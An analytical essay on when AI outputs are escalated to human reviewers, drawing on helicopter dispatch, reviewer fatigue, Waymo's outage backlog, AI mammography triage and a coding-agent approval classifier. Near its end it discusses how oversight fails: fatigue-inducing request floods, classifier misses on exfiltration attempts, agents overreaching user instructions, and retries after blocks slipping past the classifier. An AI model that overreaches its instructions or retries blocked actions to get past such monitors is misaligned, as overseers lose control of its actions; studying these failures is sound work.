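Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all make, and it can send reviewers cases where their answer won't help. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) makes the second objection to a related rule, under which the AI gets human input wherever a person is likely to disagree with it most. That rule can select a question on which the two differ widely even though neither answer helps to predict the outcome. At the benefits office, two models might often disagree about whether a letter is friendly enough but seldom about whether the payment is right. To find out whether disagreement is a useful signal, the office should compare how often the models disagree on drafts that reviewers improved and on drafts that reviewers left alone or made worse.

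## Fitting the threshold to the reviewers available

In practice, the office has a fixed number of caseworkers on any given day, although the calculations so far have assumed it could buy as many reviews as it liked at $4 each. If a review takes three minutes, Gate A's 490 escalations need about 25 reviewer hours a day and Gate B's 3,620 need 181. A caseworker who reviews for six hours a day gets through 120 drafts, so Gate A needs a little over four caseworkers and Gate B about 30.

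Suppose the office has five caseworkers, who can review 600 drafts a day. That is enough for Gate A. Under Gate B, they could spend 30 seconds on each draft instead of three minutes, or they could read 600 properly and leave 3,020 unread. If they picked the 600 at random, they would read about 31 of the 190 wrong drafts that the gate had escalated. The gate's under-triage rate would still be 5%, because it counts a draft as escalated whether or not anyone reads it. But if the unread drafts went out at the end of the day, about 169 of the 200 wrong letters would reach claimants, even if the caseworkers corrected every error they saw.

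### What an extra hour of review is worth

An office that is short of reviewers should rank its drafts by their chance of error and escalate from the top until the reviewers' hours run out. The threshold is then the chance of error in the last draft escalated.

With reviewers who correct 80% of wrong drafts and spoil 5% of good ones, the threshold based on costs alone is 10.6%. If the last draft they have time for has a 15% chance of error, reviewing it prevents $12 of harm on average, causes $4.25 of harm and costs $4, a net gain of $3.75. Reviewing the next drafts in line would gain almost as much. A caseworker reviews 20 an hour, so the first extra hour would be worth about $75 more than it costs. The office should keep adding hours until the threshold falls to 10.6%, but it shouldn't lower the threshold further just to keep reviewers busy.

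Some drafts also take longer to check than others. Checking a disputed overpayment might take ten minutes and save $20 on average, while checking for a wrong date might take one minute and save $5. When time is short, the office should rank drafts by the saving per minute, which puts the date first.

### When the crew is already out

A needless helicopter dispatch can do similar hidden harm, because the crew may be away when the next call comes. Samdal and colleagues estimated that physician teams in south-east Norway were ready for 58–70% of complex incidents. In most of the others, the free teams seem to have been too far away to help in time. Some of these incidents happened in areas with few teams, and others happened while the nearest team was busy.

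Needless dispatches caused little of this shortage. Roughly 1,900 needless responses left seven other complex incidents without a team, or about one for every 270 responses. The earlier calculation of how a flight affects other patients assumed a 5% chance that someone else would need the helicopter. The Norwegian figure is about 0.4%, and using it would lower the threshold based on lost availability to 0.4% as well. However, five of the seven incidents involved a single unit, the doctor's car at Oslo University Hospital, so the regional average is a poor guide for the busiest team.

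Overlapping calls of all kinds are more common, because a crew can also be away on a fully justified mission. Østerås (2019), in *Helicopter-based Emergency Medical Service*, reports that Norwegian services cancel 4 to 5% of missions because of another call. A rural Swedish service turned down 3.3% of 1,607 requests for the same reason, according to *The mission characteristics of a newly implemented rural helicopter emergency medical service*.

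In *The impact of concurrency conflicts on optimal location of air ambulance bases*, Røislien, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) modelled what would happen if crews were busier. They estimated from past overlaps that Norwegian helicopters were busy 4.4% of the time on average. The existing bases could reach 73.6% of incidents within 30 minutes if a helicopter were always available, but only 56.1% if each helicopter were busy 30% of the time.

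Their results also suggest that freeing crews can improve coverage more than adding helicopters. With 14 helicopters at the best possible sites, each busy 10% of the time, coverage is 84.1%. A fifteenth helicopter raises it to 86.2%, while keeping the original 14 free all the time would raise it to 91.9%. No service can eliminate busy time, but even half that gain would be larger than the gain from the extra helicopter. An office with long review queues should therefore find out how many of its escalations are unnecessary before it hires more reviewers.

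The harm to patients who miss out is harder to measure. Østerås compared patients whom helicopter crews did not attend because of an overlapping call with those they attended instead. Survival was similar overall, although the crews attended more of the critically ill. Among the 142 patients who reached hospital after an immediate threat to life, 59% of those who went by ground ambulance (33 of 56) survived to discharge, against 69% of those the helicopter crew treated (59 of 86). Østerås found a significant difference in survival, but the test also took account of how soon patients died. The difference in the shares discharged alive could be due to chance, and the helicopter patients were younger.

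Zakariassen, Østerås and colleagues (2019), in *Loss of life years due to unavailable helicopter emergency medical service*, asked a panel of doctors to assess the cases of 184 patients who needed a helicopter but didn't get one because of bad weather, an overlapping call or another non-medical reason. The panel concluded that seven of them lost a total of 18 years of life, including 9.5 years for one patient with a ruptured artery. Two others did slightly better without the helicopter, because local doctors gave them a clot-dissolving drug sooner than a distant hospital could have reopened their blocked arteries.

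This loss is small, but the study left out the one-third of cancelled missions that another helicopter completed. The county also had local doctors who could give advanced treatment. A region without that backup would probably lose more.

A needless mission also uses up the crew's working hours. Under Norwegian rules, a crew that has worked 14 of the last 24 hours must stand down for the next eight, so a wasted flight in the afternoon can leave a base without a crew that night.

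### When needless escalations wear out the reviewer

Needless escalations can make a reviewer worse at reviewing, because someone who has just approved 50 good drafts in a row may hardly read the next one. Aviation regulators limit duty hours because tired crews are dangerous, but a doctor who flies out to a sprained wrist isn't likely to overlook a crushed chest on the next call.

The share of drafts that contain errors probably matters as well as the number each person reviews. Psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Gate A's reviewers find something wrong in 39% of the drafts they open, while Gate B's do so in about 5%. Gate B's reviewers would therefore probably miss a larger share of the errors, even with the same number of drafts per person.

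Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software, which shows so many warnings that they get used to dismissing them. But dismissing a needless warning is correct, so a high dismissal rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors missed a danger.

There is less direct evidence about people who approve the actions of AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face a long series of permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

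Much of this evidence comes from developers' accounts, which can show that the problem exists but not how many errors it causes. Turan has proposed measuring how real reviewers' accuracy changes as they approve more actions, and in June 2026 knew of no earlier study that had done this.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who only supervise an automated system gradually lose the skills they need to take over from it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Caseworkers who spend two years approving letters may no longer be able to write a difficult one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. At the benefits office, each caseworker could spend one day a week writing letters without the assistant.

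### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated what fatigue would do to oversight, using the same 125 coding-agent actions as in the test of reviewer disagreement. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until they reached their capacity, the number of reviews they could do before accuracy fell. After that, accuracy dropped by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%:

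chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore catch 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
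|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from a fatigue curve that was assumed, not measured in people.

Simple arithmetic comes close to the results in the right-hand column. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees all 125 actions, the formula gives 25 perfect reviews, 40 that get steadily worse and 60 with an 80% miss rate. The average miss rate is about 52%. Turan's 57% is probably higher because of where the dangerous actions came in the sequence.

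The best escalation rates also depend on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, needed a person. An office where 2% of drafts need a person has no reason to escalate 64% of them. The best rate can also far exceed the reviewer's capacity. For a reviewer who could handle only ten actions well, Turan's best rate was still about 80 of the 125, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and without review none are caught. If exhausted reviewers caught nothing, the best rate would probably be much lower.

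The formula can still help estimate the cost of a needless escalation. Suppose a caseworker under Gate B has just reached capacity and has 40 drafts left, of which about two are wrong. Adding one more good draft to the front of the queue makes the caseworker two percentage points less likely to catch each of those errors. At $100 an error, the expected loss is about $4, the same as the cost of the review itself. If real reviewers tired at this rate, a needless escalation would cost about $8 in total.

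A flood of requests can also be deliberate, because someone who wants a harmful action approved may try to tire the reviewer first.

### Systems that keep track of workload

Turan took the idea that reviewers tire from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Most learning-to-defer systems treat a person as equally accurate all day. Zhang and colleagues point to a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual workload. One case can't establish that fatigue was the cause, but it seems a worse mistake to assume that a radiologist reads the 162nd case as well as the tenth.

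Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases it has already handed to the person and uses that count, along with the case itself, to decide who should handle the next one. The developers train it by rewarding correct answers and penalising it if the share of cases it hands over goes outside set limits. Late in a session, FALCON may therefore keep a hard case that it would have handed over earlier.

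In FALCON's simulated reviewer, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. One example starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session and then falls towards 70%. Another starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. If real reviewers warm up like this, they are also somewhat more likely to make mistakes on the first few drafts of the day, which Turan's formula doesn't account for.

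FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images when each system handed over the same share of cases. The test favoured FALCON because the simulated person tired in a way that FALCON allows for and the other methods ignore. This person was also as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one, and recovered only overnight.

The benefits office could use the same idea without any new machine learning. If its reviewers correct 80% of wrong drafts in the morning but only 50% by late afternoon, and spoil 5% of good ones throughout, the cost threshold rises from 10.6% to 16.4% during the day. A draft with a 13% chance of error is worth reviewing at ten in the morning but not at five in the afternoon. Unlike a dispatcher with a bleeding patient, the office can wait, so the best choice at five may be to hold the draft until the next morning.

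*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different limit, the number of cases each reviewer can take. If one reviewer is best at everything, an ordinary deferral system sends that person every case. The paper's system, DeCCaF, caps each reviewer's number of cases and assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors.

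Suppose an experienced caseworker and a new one each have time to review one more draft. The experienced caseworker would get a disputed overpayment right 90% of the time and a change of address 99% of the time. The new one would get them right 60% and 97% of the time. If the change of address arrives first and goes to the experienced caseworker, the new one gets the dispute, and the expected number of correct outcomes is 1.59. Swapping the two drafts raises it to 1.87.

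DeCCaF learns from past cases that only one person reviewed, which is the kind of record most offices have. It applies each day's workload limits when it assigns cases, so it doesn't need retraining when someone is on leave. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. But each analyst's accuracy stayed the same up to the limit, so someone still has to work out what the limit should be.

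Alves and colleagues also argue against training the AI model and the gate together, which many deferral systems do. Joint training lets the model perform poorly on the cases that the gate will send to people. If those people are unavailable, the model has to answer the cases it is worst at.

### When escalations arrive together

Even a well-staffed office will have queues, because escalations don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and requests that arrive at random,

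average wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

If reviews take three minutes, a request waits an average of 12 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. Norwegian helicopters can respond quickly partly because they are free most of the time, but a manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of the day may be tempted to cut their number.

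This formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is false when they have a common cause. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

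Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. It says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, although heavy traffic and other causes account for some of these. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

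City officials gave a different account of the day. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing that the problems began almost immediately. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll said responders had to move many of the cars, while Waymo's filing mentions only two such cases that it knew of. The surge in requests from cars also slowed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. An office should therefore keep some staff free for urgent calls, such as one from a claimant whose rent money has stopped, and not move them to the draft queue when it gets long.

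Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, so even if all of them had been on duty, each would have had about 12 cars to cover in the affected area. That is enough staff when only a few cars ask for help at a time. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the fault seemed to lie in how Waymo managed its operations, not in the cars' software. I think both contributed, since the software determined when a car would ask for help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days. That threshold worked for a small fleet but stayed in place as the fleet grew, and Waymo says it is now adjusting the requests to suit its current scale.

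Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a district as having a power cut, which gives every car there the same information and reduces the number of requests. Staff can then make one decision for the district instead of answering each car separately, as before. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so it could also matter which car staff helped first.

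AI agents that work together could cause similar surges much faster. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems.

### A separate plan for surges

Emergency services have separate rules for this situation. The Norwegian dispatch index defines a major incident as one with more casualties than the emergency medical system can handle. The US field triage guideline is for individual patients and doesn't cover mass-casualty incidents, where crews may have to pass over someone they would normally treat first.

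Deciding when to switch to the emergency rules can be difficult. Samdal and colleagues found that dispatchers in south-east Norway recorded 45 major incidents in 2015 alone, while another study counted only 50 in the whole country between 2000 and 2016. The benefits office would do better with a simple numerical trigger, such as a queue longer than one day's work or 200 escalations for the same reason in an hour.

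A surge could easily overwhelm this office. If a new regulation made the assistant unsure about 2,000 letters in one morning, reviewing them all would take 100 hours. The five caseworkers together have 5.5 hours a day to spare after Gate A's usual escalations, so the backlog would take 18 working days to clear.

Raising the threshold for all letters would shorten the queue, but it might release the ones that are wrong. The office should first group the letters by the reason for escalation and review a random 30 from a group, which takes 90 minutes. If none of the 30 is wrong, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the group are, which is just under the 10.6% threshold for ordinary letters. It can then release the rest, except any that look risky for another reason. For letters that stop a payment, where the threshold is 7.1%, it would need to review about 42 and find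 none wrong.

If several of the 30 are wrong in the same way, the office should hold the whole group, correct the assistant's instructions and have it write the letters again.

The office also needs to decide in advance what happens to a draft that nobody has time to read. Waymo's cars waited for an answer, which is usually the cautious choice but can block a junction when many cars do it at once. A letter can normally wait overnight without harm, but if it tells a claimant about a deadline the next day, the delay may do more damage than a small wording mistake. The office should move that letter to the front of the queue.

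## Reviewing in stages and calling off early

Helicopter services reconsider several times whether a patient needs a crew as their information improves, whereas a gate with a single threshold is applied once, to the information available at that moment. The services can also call a crew back while it is still in the air, so they can send a team early on weak evidence without flying a full mission each time the evidence turns out to be wrong.

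### From the first call to the cancellation

Many British services have a specialist desk in the ambulance control room, where a trained paramedic or dispatcher screens incoming emergency calls. Some calls trigger an immediate dispatch. In London, according to *Spotlight on Research* (2015), any one of six facts was enough to send a team immediately: a fall of more than six metres, ejection from a vehicle, the death of someone else in the same vehicle, an amputation above the wrist or ankle, a person trapped under a vehicle other than a motorcycle, or a person under a train. A bystander can report most of these without any medical knowledge.

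Other calls, such as a burn or a fall from a first-floor window, sound serious but may not be. For these, staff at the dispatch desk listen in or question the caller before deciding whether to send a crew. *Ready for Dispatch* (McLaughlin, 2022) describes the rule at the air ambulance for Kent, Surrey and Sussex in south-east England, where one trigger is enough for an immediate dispatch but a questioned call needs two.

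If the desk sends nobody, the ambulance crew can still ask for a helicopter after examining the patient.

The last decision is whether to cancel the helicopter. In the Netherlands, the ambulance crew reports from the scene to both the dispatch centre and the approaching helicopter team, and the helicopter doctor decides whether to continue. Berkeveld and colleagues list the usual grounds for cancelling: the patient is stable and unlikely to get worse within an hour, would do better going straight to the nearest trauma centre, or has already died, or the report was false.

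### What better information costs in minutes

*Detection of severe injury on scene* (Wilmer, Chalk and colleagues, 2012) compared the three ways of sending London's doctor-paramedic team. It counted a dispatch as appropriate if the team resuscitated the patient at the scene or went with them to hospital.

| What prompted the dispatch | Patients | Appropriate dispatches | Mean time to dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
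| How the injury happened | 417 | 58.7% | 4.1 minutes |
| A paramedic questioned the caller | 1,375 | 69.7% | 8 minutes |
| The ambulance crew asked | 411 | 72.2% | 21 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from questioning the caller, which took about four minutes longer and raised the share of appropriate dispatches by 11 percentage points. Waiting for the ambulance crew to examine the patient took another 13 minutes and added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

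The three groups contain different patients, though. The desk had already sent a team to the most obvious cases, so the ambulance crews were choosing among the remaining patients. The study also covers only patients the team attended, so it can't show how many each method missed.

The delay was longer in Kent, Surrey and Sussex. *Helicopter emergency medical service dispatch in older trauma* (Griggs, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) gives the time from emergency call to dispatch for all the service's patients: 7 minutes for an immediate dispatch, 9 after questioning and 36 when the ambulance crew asked. Waiting for the crew's request therefore added 29 minutes compared with immediate dispatch, against 17 minutes in London. If the journey then takes the usual half-hour or so, a team requested by the crew arrives more than an hour after the call.

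Some of this delay is unavoidable, because some patients get worse only after the ambulance arrives. But among 1,321 patients aged 65 or over, those who waited for the ambulance crew to ask for the team were the most likely to need a general anaesthetic before reaching hospital. Of these patients, 27% needed one, compared with 22% after an immediate dispatch and 14% after questioning. They were also the most likely to go to a major trauma centre.

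The dispatch criteria seem to be part of the reason. They give a lot of weight to how violent the accident was, but an older person can suffer a serious head injury by tripping on a rug. Of 120 older patients who had fallen less than two metres, only 15 got an immediate dispatch, while 62 got a helicopter because the crew asked for one. Griggs and colleagues suggest looser triggers for older people, such as lowering the speed at which a pedestrian collision counts from 40 miles an hour to 30, though they warn against loosening triggers without solid data.

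Sending a helicopter late can even be worse than not sending one. Ackermann, Curtze and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Helicopter Emergency Medical Services on endovascular thrombectomy delays*, studied stroke patients near Helsinki who needed a clot removed from a large artery in the brain. The signs that dispatchers look for correctly rule out 91 to 94% of patients without such a clot but identify only 54 to 66% of those with one. The patients they miss must wait for an ambulance crew to assess them before anyone considers a helicopter.

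The researchers simulated flights for 117 patients who had travelled by road from more than 30 kilometres away. A helicopter sent at the same time as the ambulance would have saved a median of 4.8 minutes. One sent after a 15-minute assessment would have taken 3.8 minutes longer than driving. The researchers assumed the 15-minute delay and a helicopter that was always free to fly. The health gain from simultaneous dispatch was small, at most about two cases of severe disability avoided in five years.

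### Sending early and cancelling often

Dutch services avoid much of this delay by sending helicopters readily and cancelling many of them. Berkeveld and colleagues studied 18,638 dispatches over six years in the north-west of the country, of which the service cancelled 54.5%. It cancelled 58.3% of the helicopters sent on the first call but only 15.1% of those that ambulance crews had asked for. About three-quarters of cancellations happened because the patient was stable.

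Rotterdam's figures are similar. *Patient profiles and P-HEMS specific interventions performed by a HEMS team* (Badaoui, Vianen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service there cancelled 50.8% of 36,242 dispatches between 2015 and 2023. *A review of the activation triggers and reasons for stand downs* (Evans, Hudson and colleagues, 2014) counted 226 cancellations in 561 missions in Kent, Surrey and Sussex in summer 2013. Of the cancelled missions, 61% had been immediate dispatches.

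The waste from a needless dispatch depends on how soon it is cancelled, so a service that cancels half its missions may waste little. The median Dutch cancellation came seven minutes after dispatch and five minutes into the flight, and the crew could take another call from the air. Berkeveld and colleagues estimate that cancelled missions added about 50 minutes of flying a day in total.

The option to cancel changes the threshold for sending a team, and rough figures show by how much. Suppose a needless dispatch uses 12 minutes of the crew's time, seven before the cancellation and five to fly back, while waiting for the ambulance crew delays a patient who does need the team by 29 minutes. If p is the chance that the patient needs the team, sending at once is better when

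p × 29 × (value of a patient's minute) > (1 − p) × 12 × (value of a crew's minute)

If a minute of delay for the patient is as bad as a lost minute of the crew's time, the threshold is 29%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 4%. Without cancellation, each needless dispatch would take the full hour assumed earlier for a flight, and the thresholds would be 67% and 17%. The inputs come from two countries, so the exact percentages matter less than how much cancellation lowers them.

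A helicopter may be cancelled when it could have helped the patient, and Berkeveld and colleagues had no data on such cases. In the same region in the second half of 2006, at least 19 of 203 cancelled missions were for patients who had severe injuries, went straight to surgery or intensive care, or died within a day. Some of these cancellations were probably right, because an ambulance can sometimes reach a hospital before the helicopter reaches the patient. But to justify cancelling freely, we need to count cases like these as well as show that each cancellation costs little.

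### Who should make the first decision

It seems natural to put the most expert person available at the first stage. Two studies give reasons to doubt that this helps much.

Munro, Joy and colleagues (2018), in *A novel method of non-clinical dispatch is associated with a higher rate*, studied what happened when the Kent, Surrey and Sussex service replaced the paramedics on its dispatch desk with people without clinical training. The new dispatchers followed a paper algorithm with two lists. It required a helicopter within five minutes of the emergency call if one item from the first list applied, and within ten if two items from the second did.

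| | Paramedics, 2014–15 | Non-clinical dispatchers, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatches | 2,519 | 2,184 |
| Patient needed a critical intervention | 322 (12.8%) | 332 (15.2%) |
| Immediate dispatches | 28% | 40% |
| Dispatches after questioning | 52% | 35% |
| Dispatches at the ambulance crew's request | 20% | 25% |
| Cancelled on the way | 34% | 38% |

Critical interventions included anaesthesia, blood transfusion and opening the chest. The new dispatchers reached about as many patients who received one, with 335 fewer dispatches. The median time to dispatch stayed at seven minutes. After adjustment, the odds that a dispatch led to a critical intervention were 25% higher (95% confidence interval 4% to 51%).

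The new dispatchers had the algorithm, worked only on the helicopter desk and got regular feedback on their decisions. Each also got far more practice, because there were only five of them, whereas the desk had previously been staffed by 20 paramedics who also flew. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, so the study doesn't show that clinical training is a handicap. It also had no data on patients who needed a helicopter and never got one.

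In *Introducing an on-site Helicopter Emergency Medical Service (HEMS) physician* (2025), Ulvin, Uleberg and colleagues report on five months in which an experienced helicopter doctor sat in the dispatch centre in Trondheim, Norway, during set hours. The doctor had access to live video from the scene and decided when to send the team. Compared with the trend at other times, the share of unnecessary missions was 5.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 7.4 points lower to 18.6 points higher. Only 98 missions took place with the doctor in the room, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

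Each extra person in the chain also adds time. *Factors impacting on the activation and approach times*, a study of bases in four Alpine countries, found that launches were fastest where a call passed through only one intermediary.

The first decision may need a well-chosen rule more than an expert. *Nine golden codes* looked for such a rule among the codes that call handlers in the East of England already assign to every emergency. The 25,491 helicopter dispatches it studied included 678 codes, and about 40% of the dispatches ended without the team reaching a patient. The researchers kept codes for which at least 70% of dispatches reached a patient, or at least 70% of the patients reached needed something only the helicopter team could provide. They also required that a helicopter had been sent to more than 10% of all emergencies with that code. Nine codes met these criteria, covering certain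 burns, cardiac arrests, seizures, falls and road crashes.

The researchers propose considering an immediate helicopter for all nine codes, which they expect to cut the cancellation rate to 30% or less. That may be optimistic, because the success rates come from calls that dispatchers had already selected. For some codes, dispatchers may have passed over most of the calls, and those would now get a helicopter too. The nine codes would produce 17 dispatches a day, about as many as the region already made for all reasons, so crews would have little time left for other patients. The researchers say they couldn't measure under-triage, but suspect it is well above 5%.

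### Four ways to stage an AI decision

The benefits office has at least four ways to avoid an all-or-nothing choice.

An automatic check can come between the gate and the caseworker. It is like the paramedic who questions the caller, except that it takes seconds, so the office has less reason than a helicopter service to send a reviewer first and cancel later. Doing so makes sense only when better information is slow to arrive, for example when someone has to phone a claimant's landlord. The office can then put the draft in the caseworkers' queue at once and remove it if the landlord confirms the rent before a caseworker opens it.

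The office can also pause the action until a person has reviewed it. This prevents the harm if the reviewer catches the error, but it delays every letter that is held.

The assistant can instead take a reversible version of the action. A software agent can move a folder to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. A letter can say that a payment will stop in 14 days unless the claimant objects. If as many claimants object in time as in the earlier example of reversible errors, the average cost of a wrongly stopped payment falls from $400 to $100, and the threshold for review rises from 7.1% to 10.6%. About 10% of the office's payment-stopping letters are wrong, so they would then fall just below the threshold. But the claimants who don't object may be those least able to cope with the loss, which is a reason to keep reviewing letters to claimants known to be ill or in crisis.

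Finally, the office can release a letter and recall it if a later check finds a mistake. A wrong telephone number needs only a correction the next morning.

| Arrangement | What happens before a person looks | Suits irreversible actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check first | The action waits a few seconds, then takes effect if the check clears it | Only if the check misses very little |
| Pause | The action waits | Yes, if waiting does little harm |
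| Reversible version | A weaker action takes effect | Yes, where a weaker action exists |
| Release and recall | The full action takes effect | No |

Some actions look easy to recall but are not. If a letter gives a violent former partner the claimant's new address, a second letter can't take the information back.

### How stages multiply misses

Each check that can clear a draft can also clear a wrong one. Suppose two screens each catch 95% of wrong drafts, their misses are independent, and a caseworker sees a draft only if both flag it. The share of wrong drafts that reach the caseworker is

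0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%

Adding a second screen that also misses 5% of the cases needing review raises the under-triage rate from 5% to 9.75%. A third would raise it to 14%. Two equal screens would each have to catch 97.5% of those cases to keep the rate at 5%.

The shares of good drafts escalated at each stage also multiply, so a second stage reduces needless reviews and can still be worthwhile. Suppose the office uses Gate B as its first screen, and it passes on 190 wrong drafts and 3,430 good ones each day. A second automatic check catches 95% of those wrong drafts and clears all but 300 of the good ones, so caseworkers get about 480 drafts instead of 3,620. About ten more wrong letters go out each day. If the reviewers make no mistakes, those extra errors cost the office about $950 a day, while fewer reviews save it about $12,560, before paying for the second check.

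Independence matters little when both screens must flag a draft before it goes to the caseworker. If they miss the same drafts, 95% of the wrong ones reach the caseworker, and if they never miss the same draft, 90% do. Independence matters much more when either screen can escalate a draft by itself. Two independent screens then miss only 0.25% of the wrong drafts, while two that miss the same drafts still miss 5%. Letting either screen escalate also causes more false alarms. If each independently flags 3% of good drafts, together they flag about 6%.

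Helicopter services use both arrangements. Crews can request a helicopter for a patient the dispatch desk missed, but cancelling a helicopter risks withdrawing it from a patient who needs it. McLaughlin reports that in New South Wales, clinicians at the helicopter bases can also watch the dispatch desk's list of emergencies and phone the desk if no team has been sent to a serious-looking case within five minutes.

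The first of several screens should be loose, because later screens can remove its false alarms but cannot recover the errors it clears. The caseworker is also a stage. If two successive screens each flag 95% of the wrong drafts they receive, and caseworkers correct 80% of the wrong drafts they open, the whole process corrects 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 72%, of all errors.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

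A large Swedish trial tested a form of staging in which the AI system could never clear a case alone. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the system also marked suspicious areas.

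*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) counts the interval cancers (those diagnosed between one screening and the next) among the women over two years of follow-up. The workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

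| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found more cancers in the AI-supported group, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the new method was no worse.

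The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to the women. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 for the AI-supported group. This group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced years later or never, and finding those raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women. Longer follow-up could show how many there were.

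The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the screen. One radiologist who sees a marked shadow may do better than two who see no marks. If so, the cancers were found because of the marks, and the routing only saved labour.

At least one radiologist still read every scan. If the AI wrongly gave a scan a low score, the woman lost only the second reader, so the trial is weak evidence for letting an AI system release cases unread. At the benefits office, having one person read each of the 10,000 drafts would take 500 hours a day. The Swedish rule would suit work that already gets two signatures, such as large back payments, where a risk score could decide which ones need the second.

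### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents have gone further, and many of their actions now take effect with no human check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes an alternative in which a classifier makes most of the approval decisions.

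The system allows file reads without a check, as well as edits to files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is set to block readily. A second stage runs only if the first blocks the action. It reasons about the action at more length and either confirms or lifts the block.

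On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked about 850 (8.5%). Adding the second stage cut that to about 40 (0.4%). The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms, but it can't reduce misses and may add to them.

Anthropic also tested the full system on two other sets. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Many of the misses happened because the classifier treated something the user had said as permission for an action it didn't cover.

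The 17% is the more relevant figure because the cases were real, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The signal is still strong, since an overreaching action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary one (83% ÷ 0.4%). For Gate A, that ratio is 31. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then in every 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones, along with 40 harmless ones.

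After a block, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. This spares the user most of the false alarms, since an agent can often get round a mistaken block by itself. It also gives an agent attempting a harmful action a few more tries, and the classifier could miss any of them. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts independently, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. Attempts at the same action are probably not independent, so the real figure should be lower.

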